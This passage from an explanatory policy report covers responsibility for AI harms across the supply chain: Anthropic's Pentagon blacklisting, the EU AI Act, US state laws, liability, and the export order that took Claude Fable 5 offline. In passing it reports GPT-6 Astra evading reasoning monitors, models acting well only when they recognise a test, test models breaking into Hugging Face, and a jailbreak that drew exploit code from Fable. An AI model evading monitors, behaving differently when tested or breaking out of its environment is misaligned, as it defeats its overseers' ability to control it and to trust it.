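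The courts have disagreed. Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two places. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views and found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order forbidding military contractors to do any business with the company.

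On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to act after Anthropic refused to lift its limits, and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

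On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Its wider complaint, summarised in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, was that the government could punish any American company for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the full court takes the case, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under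 the law that the appeals court considered.

Safety researchers usually regard a lab's power to limit how customers use its model as a safeguard, but the Pentagon treated it as a defect in the product. Anthropic kept its two limits and lost the Pentagon as a customer. Those limits don't apply when the Pentagon uses another company's model. A smaller lab, or one that depended on the contract, might well have given in.

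### Whether every organisation needs its own safety staff

Some people who work on AI safety outside the labs think that every organisation that adopts AI should employ someone responsible for it. They argue mainly that the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, and that only the organisation using it knows the setting. In the hospital example, the lab could not have known about the cancer protocol. Other industries reached similar conclusions earlier. Airlines have their own safety departments, even though Boeing and Airbus build the aircraft. In 2011, American bank regulators told banks to have informed people challenge the financial models they rely on, including those bought from vendors.

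The new monitoring arrangements strengthen the argument. If Anthropic's alerts go to the customer, they will be of little use unless the customer has someone who can tell whether an alert was caused by a stolen password or by an engineer working late.

The opposing case is that safety specialists are scarce and do the most good at a lab, where they can study the model's internals, look for attacks across many customers, and fix a problem once for everyone. No hospital could discover that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. Spreading the same specialists over thousands of companies might produce mostly paperwork. A 2025 survey by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and the software company Credo AI found that 77% of the organisations surveyed were working on AI governance, but about half of the people doing it worked in legal, privacy, ethics or compliance teams.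 They can write a policy, but many would need help to test an agent. The survey probably overstates how common AI governance work is, since organisations that employ privacy professionals are more likely to care about it.

The disagreement is partly about which harms matter most. People who mainly fear a model that escapes human control or helps to build a weapon will want the specialists in the labs, because a product firm can do little about either, while those mainly worried about wrong drug doses, leaked records and mistakes by AI agents will want them at product firms. The two jobs need rather different skills, so labs and product firms compete for staff less than they seem to. A software engineer who knows hospitals can learn to test a drug assistant without having trained a frontier model.

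A large hospital or bank can afford such a person and probably should have one. A clinic with ten employees can't, but it can decide who is allowed to switch the assistant off, and it can ask its supplier who reads the complaints.

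## How law divides responsibility among the firms

If a hospital's AI assistant recommends a lethal dose, the hospital can blame the software firm that sold it, the firm can blame the lab that trained the model, and the lab can blame the cancer protocol that the firm gave the model. Each would be partly right. Scholars call this the problem of many hands. Lawmakers have mostly dealt with it by assigning duties to a few roles in the supply chain.

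### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, wrote that so many officials contribute to government decisions that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. He preferred to judge each official by what that person had caused and chosen, and thought it was a mistake to blame only the person at the top or everyone collectively. He also examined the excuses officials make. People in AI often make similar ones, saying that a rival would have released the same model anyway, that the safety team only gave advice, or that nobody told the product firm about the risk.

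The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computers in the 1990s. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) extends her analysis to machine learning. Several people at a company make decisions about a program, separate teams write its parts, the program depends on other programs, and the hardware may also be at fault. So the person closest to an accident is often not the one whose decision caused it. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) adds that companies can even blame the people harmed, if those people helped develop the system. For example, a supplier might blame nurses who had tested its assistant.

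In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023), Cobbe, Veale and Singh described an "accountability horizon", the point beyond which a company can't see who else is involved or what they are doing. A hospital may know who supplied its software but not which lab trained the model inside it, and the lab usually can't tell that the hospital is using its model.

Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers from industry, academia and open-source projects for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023). Many did not think it was their job to answer the questions in ethics guidelines, or that they had the power to act on them. They often saw that work as the job of whoever came before or after them in the chain. The sample was small, and the interviews took place before most companies were building on frontier models, but engineers in today's supply chain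 could easily pass on responsibility in the same way.

*No One to Blame* (2026) distinguishes the dilution of responsibility within a company from gaps in responsibility between companies. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives three reasons for the gaps: suppliers keep known risks confidential, they may not realise they have created a risk, and some risks appear only when parts from different suppliers are combined. The methotrexate mistake is an example of the third. The paper proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. By that standard, the software firm would bear most of the responsibility for the wrong dose, and the cloud company very little.

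### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns duties mainly to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. In the hospital example, the lab is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the assistant, and the hospital is the deployer. A cloud company that only hosts another firm's model has few duties under the Act, and a chip maker has none.

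Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required the provider of a new general-purpose model to document it, give the firms that build on it enough information to understand its limits, and publish a summary of its training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and its provider must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

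A company that buys an AI system can become its provider. This happens if the company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. A hospital that set up a general chatbot to recommend drug doses could therefore take on a provider's duties without meaning to.

The Commission's guidelines use a different test for models. A firm that trains someone else's model further normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if

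computing used for the modification > ⅓ × computing used for the original training

For a model the size of Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold would be about 1.7 × 10²⁶. Reaching it would take 25,000 H100 chips more than six months. Qi and colleagues removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals for less than 20 cents, so a firm can badly damage a model's safeguards without becoming its provider. The amount of computing is a poor measure of how much a modification matters for safety, though the firm may still have duties for the product it sells.

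The stricter duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, moved the deadline for uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The dosing assistant would probably count as a medical device and fall under the later deadline. From then on, the software firm would have to manage the assistant's risks and build in logging, and the hospital would have to keep the logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee the assistant. Medical device law applies in the meantime, but regulators wrote most of it before hospitals had assistants like this.

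### Who is responsible inside the lab

Labs can show that they comply with the Act's rules for models by following the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. That chapter tries to prevent the dilution of responsibility inside a company by separating four jobs:

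- Oversight means supervising how the company manages systemic risk, and normally belongs to a board committee or another independent body.
- Ownership means managing the risks themselves, and belongs to executives whose work creates them, such as the heads of research and product.
- Support and monitoring means helping those executives and checking on them, and belongs to a senior executive such as a chief risk officer.
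- Assurance means telling the board whether the whole process works, and belongs to internal auditors or outside reviewers.

This closely resembles banking's three lines of defence, with the board added. In the arrangement the code treats as sufficient, the executive who does the monitoring must not also run research or product development. In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under a vice president of research and safety, who would not qualify for that role. OpenAI could comply by giving the role to someone else or by showing that another arrangement works as well, but it has not published who does the monitoring.

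OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May 2026, specifies which of its legal entities is responsible in each jurisdiction. OpenAI OpCo LLC, an American company, must comply with California's law. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider of OpenAI's models in the EU and must comply with the EU's code, and its own directors oversee systemic risk. This gives European regulators a company within their jurisdiction. But the people who train and test the models mostly work for the American business, and the Irish directors can presumably keep a model out of Europe more easily than they can halt its training in California.

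OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into tiers in the document. Tier 3 for cyberattacks is almost the same as the Critical threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. For loss of control, a model reaches Tier 2 if it can do an expert's complex work and reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. This tier is important because OpenAI later reported that GPT-6 Astra could evade such monitors in adversarial tests. But the company calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", so it's unclear what reaching one would oblige anyone to do.

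OpenAI also promises to review the framework every year, publish and explain material changes within 30 days, and consider every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. Its legal department oversees changes to the framework. Legal oversight makes sense for a compliance policy, but it may encourage OpenAI to promise only what the law demands.

### Three American state laws

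The United States has no comparable federal law. California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws aimed at the companies that train the largest models.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers |
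| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | A safety framework, and reports on new models | A safety framework |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Within 72 hours | Required |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Civil penalties |

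Illinois also requires independent audits from 2028, and California protects some whistleblowers. None of the three laws sets a maximum level of risk or requires a lab to get permission before releasing a model. They mostly require a lab to write, publish and follow its own rules.

The laws place no duties on a chip maker for selling chips, on a cloud company for renting out machines or reselling a model, or on a firm for building the model into a product. They cover Amazon, Google and Microsoft only if those companies train large enough models themselves. The hospital has no duties under these laws either.

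California's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It mainly covers deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. One patient's methotrexate overdose would not count. Even the Hugging Face break-in does not clearly fit the definition, because it injured nobody and began inside an evaluation.

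State fines are small for companies of this size. In the earlier invented example, a six-week delay cost a lab $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum fine for one violation. Under the EU's rules, however, a lab with $50 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of $1.5 billion. The state laws probably have more influence through publicity than through fines, because journalists, investors and plaintiffs have something specific to use against a lab that breaks its own published framework.

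### Who pays after an injury

None of these laws compensates the patient, but in Europe the new Product Liability Directive may, for products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to show that anyone was careless.

Under the directive, the patient's best claim would be against the software firm as the maker of the assistant. The lab could also be liable as the maker of a component, if the model was defective. But a component maker has a defence if the fault lies in the design of the finished product, and this lab could point to the cancer protocol and the instruction to leave out caveats. The defence would be much weaker if the model had confused two drugs with similar names. If both companies were liable for €1 million,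 the patient could collect all of it from either one, and the companies would have to settle their shares between themselves.

The directive also makes it easier for a patient to prove a case against a company that knows far more. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the patient has shown to be likely. The hospital uses the product but didn't make it, so the patient would have to sue the hospital under national negligence law.

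American law is less settled because courts disagree about whether software is a product. The leading chatbot case began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters. Her 14-year-old son had become intensely attached to one of them before he died by suicide. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

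Garcia had also sued Google, which said it had not designed or run the app. Character.AI's founders had worked on the underlying technology at Google before leaving to start the company. Google supplied Character.AI with cloud computing and rehired the founders in 2024 as part of a licensing deal. Garcia argued that Google had made a component and helped integrate it into the product, and that Google had knowingly assisted Character.AI. The judge let both claims go forward. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and other families, so no court decided whether Google was liable.

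The case is a warning to suppliers, but it doesn't make every lab responsible for every product built on its models. American law generally protects the supplier of a sound component unless the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it into the final product. A lab that only sold the hospital's software firm access to a model would have a better defence than one whose engineers had helped build the assistant. An American patient would probably find it easiest to sue the hospital for malpractice. The hospital could then try to recover the money from the software firm, depending on their contract.

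Lawsuits can also bring a lab's internal safety debates into court. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before his death, sued OpenAI. Their complaint cites the hurried safety testing of GPT-4o. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. A written warning from a safety researcher could be very damaging in such a case, which gives managers a reason to act on warnings but also a reason to discourage staff from writing them down.

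### The order that took Claude Fable offline

In June 2026, the US government forced a frontier model off the market without using any law written for that purpose. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and released Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to approved cyber defenders. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

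The order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS, Commerce's export-control bureau, can use to tell a single company privately that it needs an export licence, with immediate effect. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found the legal basis doubtful. One provision cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the order applied to foreigners from all countries. Another allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

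Commerce also had to treat using Fable as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But a Fable user receives only answers to prompts, not the model's weights. BIS had said that potential access to technology is not a release, and it treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Commerce could reply that rivals can train their own models on Fable's answers. The essay calls this reply weak because the rules don't treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled person might be able to reconstruct its source code.

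In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic to the government. He thought some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone carry out a cyberattack. But banning all foreign access would be justified only if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, and the two sides disagreed about that. He also pointed out that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if existing law clearly covered such access.

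The government's concern began with a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Rasser (2026) reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to the Treasury secretary, and that the order came at the end of a 24-hour scramble. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation, according to S&P Global (2026). He also acknowledged that other departments had not formally reviewed it.

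Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company argued that applying the same standard to every lab would stop nearly all new releases. It later reported that all eight other models it tested could produce the same exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake, but if the results are right, removing Fable did almost nothing to reduce the danger from this technique. The government may have feared that the same method would work on more serious flaws, but it published no evidence of this.

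On 26 June, Commerce allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

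Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. In *AI #173*, thezvi had argued that Anthropic couldn't fix the problem without making the model worse at programming, because finding a flaw to repair it takes the same skill as finding one to attack. Anthropic found a narrow fix, but he was right that it would have a drawback, as the classifier interrupts more harmless coding work.

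Amazon invests in Anthropic, supplies it with chips and cloud computing, and competes with it. Amazon was probably right to report what it had found, but few safety researchers inside a lab could get a cabinet secretary to act on a finding within a day. The order also hurt firms that had no part in the dispute but had built products on Fable. They lost the model without warning, and one, Legion LegalTech, told a court that the loss threatened its survival. Rozenshtein warned that controls on foreign employees could also lock out some of the researchers a lab needs to fix the fault.

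### A regulator that could block a release

Only days before the order, Dario Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block releases. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they can carry passengers. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model or reverse its release, but only because of those dangers and with safeguards against political favouritism. The testers could work for a public agency or for government-authorised private organisations.

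President Trump's executive order of 2 June had set up a lighter, voluntary programme under which labs can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Rasser thinks the Fable episode, ten days later, showed that the programme was not enough. He wants Congress to create an independent agency, with CAISI as its technical core, that would have 30 days to review each frontier model before release. In an emergency it would have 72 hours to check a specific claim and could then issue a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency published a written finding within 30 days, and the company could challenge it in court.

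Rasser also wants the agency to have several remedies, so that it wouldn't have to choose between doing nothing and removing a model:

| What the agency finds | What it could require |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A fix and monitoring |
| Moderate help with misuse | Conditions on release, narrower access and more logging |
| A high-risk ability with safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions until the lab fixes them |
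| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

If Anthropic's account is accurate, Amazon's finding belonged in the top row. Anthropic has proposed a way to grade such findings with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The method would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. Amazon's technique would score low on added ability and probably high on ease of discovery, since asking a model to fix code takes no special knowledge.

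One objection is that politicians would abuse the power. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic for refusing its contract terms, and a future administration could punish a lab by finding its models unsafe. Fixed terms for the agency's leaders, written findings and court review would make this harder but not impossible. But the government already has a cruder version of the power, and one that Congress had defined would be easier to challenge than a private letter. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the order set a precedent that labs need the government's permission to release a frontier model. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has tools to limit their models if they don't follow the voluntary route, and OpenAI restricted the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request later that month.

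The agency might also come to serve the largest labs, which know the most about the technology and can most easily afford the tests. Amodei's support for licensing is a reason to check whether the rules would favour Anthropic. Rasser's remedies include public funding instead of industry fees, several competing evaluators, and cooling-off periods for staff. He points out that companies influence the present system too, since the Fable order began with a private report from one of Anthropic's competitors.

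A lack of money and expertise is a more practical obstacle. CAISI has about 30 employees and has received roughly $30 million since 2024. Rasser cites an estimate that it would need about $84 million a year to be properly equipped, which is very little compared with the cost of frontier training. Hiring would be harder than funding, since the labs want the same people. A 30-day review could also delay useful products, though Rasser expects it to overlap with the testing labs already do.

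Amodei takes seriously the argument that regulators often know too little to weigh complicated costs and benefits. He says this is why Anthropic supported only transparency laws in 2025, when it was still unclear what form the risks would take. He now thinks the evidence is strong enough for binding rules, at least for the four dangers on his list. Kessler, by contrast, told Congress that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security.

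Truth on the Market's *You Can't Export-Control the Future* argues that controls on models are misplaced, because AI is hard to contain and most dangerous where people use it. This is a good argument about drug doses, since no release test would have caught the hospital's mistake, which depended on a document that the software firm added later. It is less convincing about a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon, because nobody can supervise every place where someone might use it.

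A regulator that could only block releases would also miss some of the most serious accidents. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so OpenAI would not have needed permission to release them at that point. To prevent such an accident, the regulator would need some authority over training and internal use. A lab runs many experiments every day, so a 30-day review of each would be unworkable. The regulator could instead set standards for isolation and monitoring and inspect the lab without notice, but it would need people who understand frontier training nearly as well as the lab's own staff.
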